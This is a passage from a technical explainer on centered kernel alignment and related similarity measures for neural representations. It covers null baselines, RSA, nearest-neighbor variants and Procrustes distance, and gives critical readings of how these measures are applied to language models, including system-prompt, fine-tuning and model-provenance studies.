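The score now depends only on how the two networks pack the features into neurons, not on the feature values. If A and B are independent random Gaussian matrices, it averages about p/(p + f + 1), which is the null baseline formula with the number of features in place of the number of inputs. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons in each network, the score averages about 0.09, even though both networks encode exactly the same features.

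The information is still recoverable if few features are active at once. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from a few measurements, shows that on the order of k·ln(f/k) neurons are enough when at most k of the f features are active. For ten active features out of 1,000, this is about 46 neurons, up to a constant factor.

Packing features into fewer neurons can reverse a ranking, so that networks with less in common score higher. If two networks share only a fraction u of their features, the score is about u·p/(p + f + 1), where p is the number of neurons and f the number of features in each network. Two networks with 500 neurons and 1,000 features each score 0.17 if they share half their features, while two networks with 100 neurons each and the same 1,000 features score 0.09. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

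Correcting for the number of inputs does not help because the score stays low even with unlimited inputs. Chun and colleagues' correction for too few neurons would bring the score in the random case back to 1, but it assumes that the neurons are a random sample, and the neurons of a trained layer are not.

Liu and colleagues instead recommend comparing the features themselves. Researchers can estimate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In simulations, the estimated features predicted the other network's activations much better than the raw activations did, as they did for most pairs of layers from the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP. These tests used linear regression, not CKA.

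In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found similar gains with scores based on matching neurons one to one or predicting them by regression. They trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features. Replacing neurons with autoencoder features raised the matching score for networks of 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for networks of 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron pairs shared few features.

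Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random packing is a worst case. Networks trained in similar ways may pack features similarly, and some features may have their own neurons. Wide image networks with different seeds have high CKA scores, which would be impossible if they packed their features independently and at random with heavy compression. The theory also assumes that features are uncorrelated, but real features occur together.

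### Joining two networks

When Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks with a trained linear layer, some junctions worked well even though their CKA scores differed. They ran two further experiments to examine this discrepancy.

In the first, they fitted the connecting layer so that the lower network's activations matched the upper network's as closely as possible. They then trained the layer on the task and tracked CKA between the transformed activations and the upper network's original activations. CKA fell as the joined network improved. The closest overall match is not the best one for the task, because errors matter more in directions that the later layers use.

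In the second, they cut one network in two and joined it to itself through a layer that initially changed nothing. They trained this layer to keep the network's accuracy while lowering CKA. The score fell from 1 to below 0.7 with practically no loss of accuracy. For comparison, joining two separately trained ResNets gave an average CKA of 0.92. Using too few inputs cannot explain the drop, because that biases plug-in CKA upward.

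A high CKA score does not guarantee a working connection either. Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at exactly 1 but usually breaks the network unless the next layer's weights change too. Csiszárik and colleagues also cite a case from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. In that case, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

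## Which other similarity measures are related to CKA?

Most measures that researchers use alongside CKA also make a table of pairwise relations for each network and then compare the two tables. They differ in what the tables contain and in how many of the pairs affect the result.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists have used representational similarity analysis (RSA) under that name since 2008. For each system, RSA computes a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, often the squared Euclidean distance between their activation vectors, and collects these values in a representational dissimilarity matrix D. The score is a correlation or a cosine between the two systems' matrices.

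Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. With squared Euclidean distances and the cosine, they coincide exactly, and the proof takes a few lines. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row of D and the second is constant down each column. Centering removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 appears in both networks' matrices and cancels in the cosine, so the result is linear CKA. In the four-input example, the first row of D for X is 0, 4, 2, 2. Centering turns it into −2, 2, 0, 0, which is −2 times the first row of K.

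The identity holds for any kernel if D contains squared distances in the kernel's feature space. For a Gaussian kernel, these are 2 − 2k(x, x′), which increase with the distance between x and x′ and level off at 2. Gaussian CKA is therefore a centered RSA in which all far-apart pairs have nearly the same dissimilarity.

Common implementations of representational similarity analysis (RSA) give different values from CKA because they skip the centering or compare the distance matrices in a different way. The squared distances above the diagonal are 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 for X and 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 16 for Y.

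| Comparison of the two distance matrices | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Cosine after centering (linear CKA) | 0.86 |
| Cosine without centering | 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation of the entries above the diagonal | 0.56 |
| Spearman rank correlation of the same entries | 0 |

Pearson's correlation subtracts one overall mean, whereas centering subtracts the mean of every row and column. Spearman's correlation depends only on the ranking of the values. Inputs 1 and 2 form one of the two most distant pairs in X but the closest pair in Y, which exactly offsets the agreement on inputs 3 and 4.

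Without centering, the cosine between the squared distances cannot reach 0, because squared distances are never negative. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a case with three inputs where linear CKA is 0 and the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. This happens, for example, when one network places the inputs at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, while the other places the first and third at the same point and the second 3 units away. The squared distances are 1, 4, 1 and 9, 0, 9, so their cosine is 18/54 and their Pearson correlation is −1.

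The inflation is far worse in wide layers, because random points in many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. For two unrelated layers with p neurons of equal variance, the uncentered cosine is about p/(p + 2), or 0.9995 for 4,096 neurons, and using more inputs does not lower it.

The dissimilarity can also differ. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which compares brain areas with network layers, uses 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. This measure ignores the mean and size of each vector, and rotating the neurons can change it. Inputs 1 and 3 of X, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a correlation of −1 across the two neurons. After the 45-degree rotation, input 1 becomes (0.71, 0.71), which doesn't vary across neurons, so its correlation with any other input is undefined. The variants can still agree in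 practice. The brain study's main analyses gave consistent results when repeated with Spearman's correlation and with CKA.

### Keeping only shared neighbors

CKA takes every pair of inputs into account, however unrelated. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They propose that networks trained on different data converge on one way of representing the world. Early comparisons with CKA had shown only a weak trend toward convergence, so they turned to measures based on nearest neighbors.

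One of these is centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA). Let α(i, j) be 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbors of input i in both networks, and 0 otherwise. An input is never its own neighbor. With K̄ and L̄ for the centered Gram matrices,

A(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j) · K̄ᵢⱼ · L̄ᵢⱼ,

CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L)).

In A(K, K), both neighbor lists come from the same network, so the sum runs over all nk of its neighbor pairs. When k covers all the other inputs, every pair counts and CKNNA becomes CKA without the diagonal terms. Those terms produce most of CKA's null baseline, so removing them lowers the score for two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons each, compared on 1,000 inputs, from 0.80 to about 0.004.

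*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) instead restricts all three sums to the neighbors that both networks share. This change can reverse a conclusion. Suppose k is 10, the networks share one neighbor for each input, and all the kernel values involved are equal. The first formula gives 0.1 because nine of each input's ten neighbors differ between the networks. The second gives 1 because it leaves those nine out of the denominator too. A published CKNNA score is hard to interpret unless the paper says which neighbors the denominator includes.

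Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, build the restriction into the kernel. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) takes its kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Each input has a nonzero similarity only to its k nearest neighbors,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where d is a distance and ρᵢ is the distance from input i to its nearest neighbor. The scale σᵢ takes whatever value makes row i of the table add up to a constant r, the same for every input, so a lone outlier cannot dominate the score. The table is not symmetric, because j can be a neighbor of i without i being a neighbor of j, and it is therefore not a Gram matrix in the strict sense. MKA subtracts only the row means. Since these are all r/n, the formula simplifies to

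MKA = (⟨K, L⟩ − r²) / √((⟨K, K⟩ − r²)(⟨L, L⟩ − r²)).

Islam and colleagues tested MKA on shapes with a known structure. In one test, 500 points lay on five concentric rings, which then merged one by one. A good measure should give a lower similarity to the original after each merger. CKA did not track the mergers, while MKA ranked the stages correctly for every k they tried. In a test modeled on the moving cubes of Davari and colleagues, CKA fell as two clouds of points moved apart, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value.

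On the ReSi benchmark, MKA's advantage depended on the domain. It had the best average rank on images, while local measures performed about equally on graphs. On language, tested with BERT and ALBERT on MNLI sentence pairs, Gaussian CKA was clearly best, so there is little reason so far to prefer MKA for language models. A simpler variant, which keeps the Gaussian kernel but sets all similarities outside the k nearest neighbors to zero, did as well as MKA overall and better in many cases. The gains seem to come more from restricting the kernel to neighbors than from UMAP's scaling.

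### Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap

Huh and colleagues used a still simpler measure, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, for their main results. It is the average of |S(i) ∩ T(i)|/k over all inputs i, where S(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbors of input i in the first network and T(i) is the corresponding set in the second. CKNNA reduces to this overlap when all kernel values between neighbors are equal.

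The overlap contains no kernel values and, as Gröger and colleagues note, depends only on the order of the distances from each input. Any change that preserves the neighbor sets leaves it the same, even if the order within a set changes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that, if no two distances from the same input are equal, the overlap is 1 at every k exactly when the two networks agree on every comparison of the form "is i closer to j than to l?" This is because the k-th neighbor is the only input added when the set grows from k − 1 to k inputs, so having the same sets at every k means having the same ranking.

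The Jaccard similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues recommend for images, uses the same sets but divides the number of shared neighbors by the size of the sets' union. If two networks share 5 of 10 neighbors, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15 ≈ 0.33.

The null baseline, the average overlap over all shuffles, is exactly k/(n − 1), regardless of the width of the layers or the spread of their variances. Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, which gives a baseline of about 0.01.

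Overlap and CKA can give very different scores. In the earlier example with ten categories, CKA was 0.92 although the two networks shared only the category structure. With 1,000 images per category and k = 10, nearly all of an image's neighbors belong to its own category, and the two networks share about 10 in 999 of these neighbors, an overlap of 0.01. Conversely, moving a whole cluster of inputs far away can reduce CKA to nearly 0 but hardly changes the overlap, because most inputs keep their neighbors.

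The result also depends on k. At k = 999 in the category example, every neighbor set is the whole category, so the overlap is 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the overlap reaches 1 for any two networks as k approaches the size of the data set. With k fixed, more inputs make the test stricter, because the ten nearest of a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that the overlap between vision and language models fell sharply on larger data sets when k was fixed but stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the data set. Two overlap scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same k and n.

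### Distances between networks

Comparing many networks at once, for example to cluster them, requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to B can't exceed the distance from A to X plus the distance from X to B. The quantity 1 − CKA violates it. Suppose X has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, A contains only the first, and B contains only the second. The linear CKA of X with either is 0.71, and that of A with B is 0. The distance from A to B is therefore 1, but the distances from A to X and from X to B add up to only 0.59.

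CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the arccosine of CKA is a proper distance, as Williams, Kunz and colleagues explained in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). In the example, this distance is 45 degrees for each half of the detour and 90 degrees for the direct route.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which did well in the tests by Ding and colleagues, compares the activations more directly. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations and reflections R, after one pads the narrower layer with zeros. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of YᵀX, the factors by which this matrix stretches its principal axes. Then

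P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

Linear HSIC uses the squares of the singular values of YᵀX, since ‖YᵀX‖² = s₁² + s₂² + …, while the Procrustes distance uses their sum. In the four-input example, the singular values are 2 and 4, so the squared Procrustes distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂) = 4 + 10 − 12 = 2. It equals 2 because two of the inputs each moved by 1. Dividing the sum of the singular values by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ gives a cosine of 6/√40 ≈ 0.95, compared with 0.86 for CKA.

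Without the squares, small directions count for more in the Procrustes cosine than in CKA. Between a layer and a copy that keeps only its largest principal directions, the Procrustes cosine is the square root of the share of variance those directions hold. In the 768-neuron example, 23 directions held 52% of the variance, which gives a Procrustes cosine of 0.72 but a CKA of 0.99. This explains why the Procrustes distance detected the deleted directions in BERT earlier than CKA did.

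The same property increases the similarity that unrelated layers show by chance. For two unrelated layers with p neurons of equal variance and many more inputs than neurons, the Procrustes cosine is about 0.85·√(p/n). With 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the cosine is about 0.19, while plug-in CKA is 0.05. Xiong and colleagues proved that the squared Procrustes distance, like CKA, has no unbiased estimator.

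The Procrustes distance is also a function of the two Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, although its definition involves a mapping between neurons. The distance depends on the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which equals the trace of (K^½ L K^½)^½, known in quantum information theory as the fidelity. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) worked out this correspondence in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*.

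Procrustes belongs to a family of shape metrics in which a parameter controls how much the variances of the directions are equalized before rotating. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats a network's layers as points along a path. It equalized the variances fully to make layers of different shapes and types easier to compare, which brings the metric close to CCA.

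### What a CKA value says about linear readouts

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* points out that the full matrix of distances between inputs determines what any linear decoder can read from a representation. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) turned this general point into an exact statement about CKA.

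Let a task be a list z of n target values, one for each input. For the first network, choose weights w that maximize

(1/n)·zᵀXw − (b/2)·‖w‖².

The first term rewards agreement between the readout Xw and the target, and the second penalizes large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(nb), and the readout is XXᵀz/(nb), which is the Gram matrix K applied to the target, up to a constant. The second network's readout Yv is Lz in the same units. Their inner product is zᵀKLz. If the entries of z are random, uncorrelated and of variance 1, its average over tasks is ⟨K, L⟩. Normalizing gives

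CKA = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √(E‖Xw‖² · E‖Yv‖²).

In the four-input example, X and Y both give the readout (2, −2, 0, 0) when the target is 1 for input 1, −1 for input 2 and 0 for the others. When the target is 1 for input 3, −1 for input 4 and 0 for the others, X gives (0, 0, 2, −2) and Y gives (0, 0, 8, −8). The two readouts point in the same direction for each target, but they are equal in size for the first target and differ by a factor of four for the second, which lowers CKA to 0.86.

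A CKA of 0.86 is therefore a cosine pooled over tasks and dominated by those with the largest readouts, not the share of tasks on which the networks agree. The tasks are also unlike real ones, because similar inputs have targets as unrelated as those of any other pair. Agreement on a particular task can be very different from the CKA. In the earlier example of two Gram matrices with a CKA of 0.95, one satisfied Ly = 0, so its readout of the labels y is zero, while the other's is not. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing targets to suit the comparison. They also give the best and worst cases over all targets of length 1, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. The smallest can be negative.

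The readout behind CKA is weak. Its weights are proportional to Xᵀz, as are those of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero weights on a centered layer. Penalizing the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives ordinary least squares, and the same average then equals the mean squared canonical correlation of CCA. For X and Y this value is 1, because least-squares readouts recover exactly the same signals from both. GULP, a distance from 2022, penalizes both the output and the weights, as ridge regression does. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on how strong a readout one wants to assume.

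Harvey and colleagues also relate the readouts to the Procrustes distance. Scale both Gram matrices to trace 1, so that the squared Procrustes distance P² lies between 0 and 2. If E is the average squared difference between the two readouts and R the participation ratio of K − L, then

2 − √(4 − R·E) ≤ P² ≤ √(R·E).

If E is 0.01 and R is 2, P² lies between 0.005 and 0.14, so the networks are close by both measures. If R is 100, the same E allows P² to be anywhere between 0.27 and 1. Many small differences add up in the Procrustes distance but barely affect an average readout. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar readouts, but the converse holds only if the networks differ in few directions.

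### How much the choice matters

Across the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, most measures ranked the pairs of models similarly. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and two adjacent layers match up to a linear map, their individual neurons must match too. They conclude that the choice of measure then matters little. But only about 1% to 6% of neurons matched in the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues compared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

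In the table, n is the number of inputs, p the number of neurons and k the number of neighbors. Baselines that involve p assume equal variances.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Local or global | Link to HSIC | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, overall scale | Global | HSIC divided by the geometric mean of the self-HSICs | p/(p + n + 1); 0 if debiased |
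| RSA, cosine of squared distances, uncentered | Shift, rotation, overall scale | Global | Equals linear CKA after centering | p/(p + 2) |
| RSA, correlation distance, then Pearson or Spearman | Mean and size of each activation vector | Global | No exact one | 0 |
| CKNNA | Changes to pairs that are not neighbors, if the centering terms stay fixed | Local; global for large k | HSIC's sum over shared neighbors only | At most k/(n − 1) |
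| MKA | Changes outside the k nearest neighbors | Local | HSIC-like sum, centered by rows only | Near 0 if no input is its own neighbor |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap | Anything that preserves neighbor sets | Local | None; CKNNA with equal kernel values | k/(n − 1) |
| Arccosine of CKA | Same as CKA | Global | Angle between centered Gram matrices | Arccosine of CKA's baseline |
| Procrustes cosine | Shift, rotation, overall scale | Global, with more weight on small directions | Singular values of YᵀX, unsquared | 0.85·√(p/n) if p is much smaller than n |

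## How is CKA used on language models, and what has it found?

A language model produces one activation vector per token at every layer, so researchers have to decide whether each row of the activation matrix represents a single token, the last token of a text or the average over a text's tokens. They also choose where in the layer to record activations, which texts and CKA estimator to use, and how many rows to include. Some of these choices can move a CKA score from near 0 to near 1.

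### Tokens, last tokens and averages

Treating every token as a row turns 300 texts of 128 tokens into 38,400 rows, but tokens from the same text are not independent. Activations in early layers also largely reflect the input word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers on the activations of 25 models to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, a linear classifier was 80% to 100% accurate in early layers and less accurate in deeper ones. Accuracy for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed at about 90% or more across layers. The early layers of two models given the same text will therefore be similar partly because the input words are the same.

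Most current language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. That vector also depends on the last token itself. If half the texts end in a full stop and half in a question mark, punctuation may become one of the main ways the vectors vary in both models.

When activations are averaged over all the tokens of an input, the first token can dominate the average. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged short inputs this way and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 between practically any two inputs, even randomly chosen ones, because a single early token had activations so large that it determined the average regardless of content. He therefore left out the first position for every model that reads from left to right.

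For example, suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and is the same in every text, while the other tokens have unrelated vectors of length 10. In a text of ten tokens, the first token contributes a vector of length 100 to the average, and the other nine together contribute a vector of length about 3. The averages for two such texts have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

CKA avoids this problem only if all texts have the same number of tokens, because centering then removes the first token's constant contribution. If texts have 5 to 15 tokens, the first token contributes 200 to the average for the shortest texts and 67 for the longest. In this example, that variation makes up 99.4% of the variance of the averages. Two models whose representations had nothing in common except this dependence on length would have a CKA above 0.999.

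### When one direction holds most of the variance

Some models have dominant directions even without averaging. Li and Subramani counted how many principal directions they needed to explain 50% to 95% of the variance in each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, very few directions explained even 95% of the variance, and the number rose again only in the last layers. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number of directions fell gradually instead of collapsing. The collapse coincided with very large activations in a few neurons. The largest activation was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

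CKA weights each pair of principal directions by the product of their variances, so a direction that holds nearly all the variance in both layers determines the score. In the table's example, each layer has one direction with 95% of the variance and spreads the other 5% evenly over 100 directions. The first two rows assume unlimited inputs, and the last two give the null baseline of plug-in CKA.

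| Situation | CKA with the dominant direction | CKA without it |
|---|---|---|
| The layers agree only on the dominant direction | 0.99997 | 0 |
| The layers agree on everything else | 0.00003 | 1 |
| The layers are unrelated, 128 inputs | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| The layers are unrelated, 10,000 inputs | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A dominant direction can push CKA toward 1 if the two models have their extreme activations on the same tokens, or toward 0 if they have them on different tokens.

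*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger Qwen3-4B, although the two models solved 24.5% and 82.9% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. When the researchers removed a few neurons with massive activations, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth in the two models. The CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

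Cárdenas Piepereit found a CKA of under 0.02 between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, which he attributed to outlier neurons. Untrained copies of the same networks scored 0.81 to 0.82. The small number of inputs may explain much of this difference, since his similarity analysis used 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs. With 48 inputs, plug-in CKA between two unrelated layers is about 0.80 if their participation ratio is 200 and about 0.02 if it is 1. Both the trained and untrained scores are therefore about what chance could produce.

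Dropping the dominant neurons before scoring has become a common remedy, but it raises the participation ratio and therefore the null baseline. In the table, the baseline for 128 inputs rises from 0.01 to 0.44, so anyone who drops neurons needs debiased CKA or many more inputs. The score is also no longer invariant to rotation, because which neurons are dropped depends on the coordinates.

The dominant neurons carry useful information. Yang and colleagues trained the 1.7B model to match the activations of the 4B model. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 46.2% in ten steps and then fell to 11.3%, while the cosine similarity between the matched activations kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98. When they left the dominant neurons out of the training objective, the final accuracy was even lower, at 5.6%. It is therefore safer to report CKA both with and without these neurons, along with the share of variance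 in the largest direction.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Comparisons within one model avoid some of these difficulties, because both sides have the same width and process the same tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues used such a comparison to study forgetting. They continued training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

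To see whether the representations differed too, the researchers fed random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new tasks, to the original model and its fine-tuned versions. They measured similarity with the plug-in form of CKNNA, the nearest-neighbor variant of CKA, without a null baseline. The similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

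The missing baseline matters more than usual here because this version of CKNNA leaves unshared neighbors out of both the numerator and the denominator. Neighbors usually have positive kernel values, so the score stays well above 0 even if the two models' values are unrelated. If the values have mean m and standard deviation s in both models, unrelated values give a score of about 1/(1 + (s/m)²), which is 0.5 when s equals m and 0.8 when s is half of m. A score of 0.56 could therefore mean that supervised fine-tuning preserved roughly half of the local structure or almost none of it. The difference from 0.94 is still large, and it agrees with the benchmark results.

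In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from several measures. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities had moved on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%.

### System prompts

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the user's message, such as a role to play or a rule to follow. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to measure how much system prompts change the way a model processes a question. They tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20 system prompts and 100 questions. For each question, they computed linear CKA between a layer's activations with and without the system prompt, with one row per token, and then averaged the scores over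 the questions. They counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95.

| Type of prompt | Example | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Act as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Act as a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The pattern was the same in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%.

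The estimator is plug-in CKA, and it is computed on few rows, since a question of 20 tokens gives only 20. With 20 rows, two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons of equal variance would score 0.995, well above the threshold for "changed". Real layers spread their variance less evenly, but unrelated layers with a participation ratio of only 20 would still score 0.49.

Usama and Chang use the term "null distribution" for the scores between activations under identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. These scores are a ceiling and don't show how unrelated activations would score. Usama and Chang place their threshold of 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below this average, but their figures give (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003, or about 16.

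They also proved that CKA responds only weakly to small changes. If a prompt adds a matrix E to the centered activations X, then to leading order

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖.

The drop in CKA grows with the square of the change, so a prompt that shifts the activations three times as far in the same way lowers the score about nine times as much. A fixed threshold can miss moderate changes. In the experiments, the size of E in the middle layer predicted the share of changed layers well within each model, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95.

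Outlier neurons may account for some of the differences between families. Prompts changed only 3.6% to 20.1% of the layers in the six Qwen2.5 models, compared with about 46% in the Gemma-2 models, 64.2% in Llama-3.1-70B and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Qwen2.5 is also the only one of these families where Li and Subramani found the variance concentrated in a few directions, which would keep CKA high even if the prompt changed the other directions. Usama and Chang attribute the differences to architecture and training, but did not repeat the analysis without the dominant directions.

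One experiment tested whether the changed layers affect the output by rerunning coding questions under each prompt, with the activations of the five most changed layers replaced by those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of 17 models, this altered the share of code in the answer more than replacing the five least changed layers did. The result supports using CKA to locate the effect of formatting, but the experiment did not measure refusals, so it cannot confirm that safety prompts have a shallow effect.

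Their strongest claim is that a restrictive safety prompt and the prompt "You have no restrictions" use nearly identical pathways. The evidence is a correlation of 0.997 between the two prompts' CKA scores across layers, each measured against the run without a prompt. But two prompts could have similar scores against that run at every layer while changing the activations in different ways. Testing whether they have the same effect would require comparing the activations under the two prompts directly.

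### Damaged text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared a model's activations on clean and damaged versions of the same text. They cut 300 Wikipedia passages to 128 tokens each and altered 5%, 30% or 50% of each passage in six ways, including random characters, typing errors, random tokens and shuffling. They computed plug-in linear CKA between the clean and damaged activations in GPT-2, after dropping the five neurons with the highest variance on the clean text. They did not report a null baseline.

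CKA generally fell as the damage increased. Random characters and typing errors gave the lowest scores, while shuffling gave comparatively high ones. Much of this ordering may come from misaligned rows. A typing error can split one word into several tokens, which moves every later token down a few rows. Row 40 then belongs to different words in the clean and damaged texts, and CKA falls even if the model processes each word much as before. Chan and colleagues point out that their scores for character and word changes mix this misalignment with changes in the model's processing.

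Shuffling has the opposite problem. It reorders one continuous stretch of tokens, so a model that reads from left to right produces the same activations for everything before that stretch. If the shuffled 30% starts at a random place, on average about a third of the rows are identical in both versions. Random edits scattered through the text leave far fewer rows unchanged.

The cleanest comparison uses the same edited positions for two kinds of token replacement. The researchers compared random replacements with HotFlip, an attack that picks the replacement tokens that most damage the model's predictions. At 30% damage, HotFlip lowered CKA more than random replacements did. It also raised the model's average prediction error per token (negative log-likelihood) to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random replacements and 3.9 for clean text. Both edited versions have the same number of tokens and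 the same edited rows, so row alignment cannot explain the difference.

### The network of sites inside a model

A CKA map can also be the input to another analysis. Neuroscientists describe the brain's organization by measuring which regions are active together, then arranging the regions along an axis so that those with similar connections lie close together. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, applied this procedure to six pairs of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, where each pair was a base model and a version trained to reason.

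They recorded activations at 11 sites in each layer, such as the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, while the model read 87 mathematics problems. A model with 32 layers has 352 such sites. The rest of the procedure was:

1. Compute linear CKA between every two sites, with all tokens of all problems as rows.
2. Keep the highest 10% of the scores in each row of the resulting map.
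3. Compute the cosine similarity between every two rows, so that two sites count as similar if they resemble the same other sites.
4. Turn these similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from site to site, and use the walk's main direction of variation to give each site one coordinate.
5. Rotate the coordinates of the reasoning model to match those of the base model as closely as possible, and measure how far each layer has moved.

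The overall arrangement was similar before and after reasoning training. The largest movements were concentrated in one band of neighboring layers, making up 15% to 35% of the model. The weights had not changed most in this band, since the median rank correlation between a layer's movement and its weight change was −0.014.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the band mattered by copying its weights from the reasoning model into a third version of the model, trained to follow instructions, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition for high school students. Copying equally wide bands that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. With the chosen band, the model still solved 91.9% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 82.2% for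 the other bands.

This is better evidence than a CKA map alone because it predicts the result of an intervention. But the steps after CKA also contributed to the method's success. When the researchers chose bands directly from the layers whose rows in the CKA map had changed most, those bands did worse in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

The result depended heavily on the input texts. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on AIME problems, the new band overlapped the original one in two of six models for the 2024 problems and in none for the 2025 problems. On the original problems, the chosen band beat the average of three random bands in five of six models. Bands chosen from AIME problems and tested on the same problems beat the random average in three models for 2024 and in one for 2025. The reasoning models were less accurate on AIME, and Lee and colleagues suggest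 that useful changes show up more clearly on problems within a model's abilities.

The scores are plug-in CKA, and the main text gives no null baseline for them. The 87 problems are 200 to 300 characters long, or roughly 6,000 tokens in total. With that many tokens, unrelated sites with equal variances would score about 0.41 at 4,096 neurons and 0.70 at 14,336. Sites in the feed-forward part are often much wider than the others, and step 2 keeps only the highest scores, so width could influence which sites appear connected. The two models in a pair have the same widths, so comparing them should cancel part of this bias, but not all of it if training changed how many dimensions the activations occupy.

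The researchers also followed OLMo 3 7B through its published training stages. The pattern in layers 8 to 14 was 9% complete after 1,000 steps, 41% after 2,000 and 97% after 12,000. Its development correlated with accuracy across the training stages at 0.91 to 0.97. Accuracy on AIME then rose by another 13 to 18 points while the pattern barely changed, so the pattern accounts for only part of what the model learned.

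### Was one model derived from another?

REEF (Representation Encoding Fingerprints) uses CKA to test whether one language model was derived from another. It runs both models on the same texts and compares their representations. This is useful because a developer can take an openly released model, train it further and present the result as new work. Knowing a model's origin helps overseers establish which earlier safety tests, licenses and known flaws apply to it.

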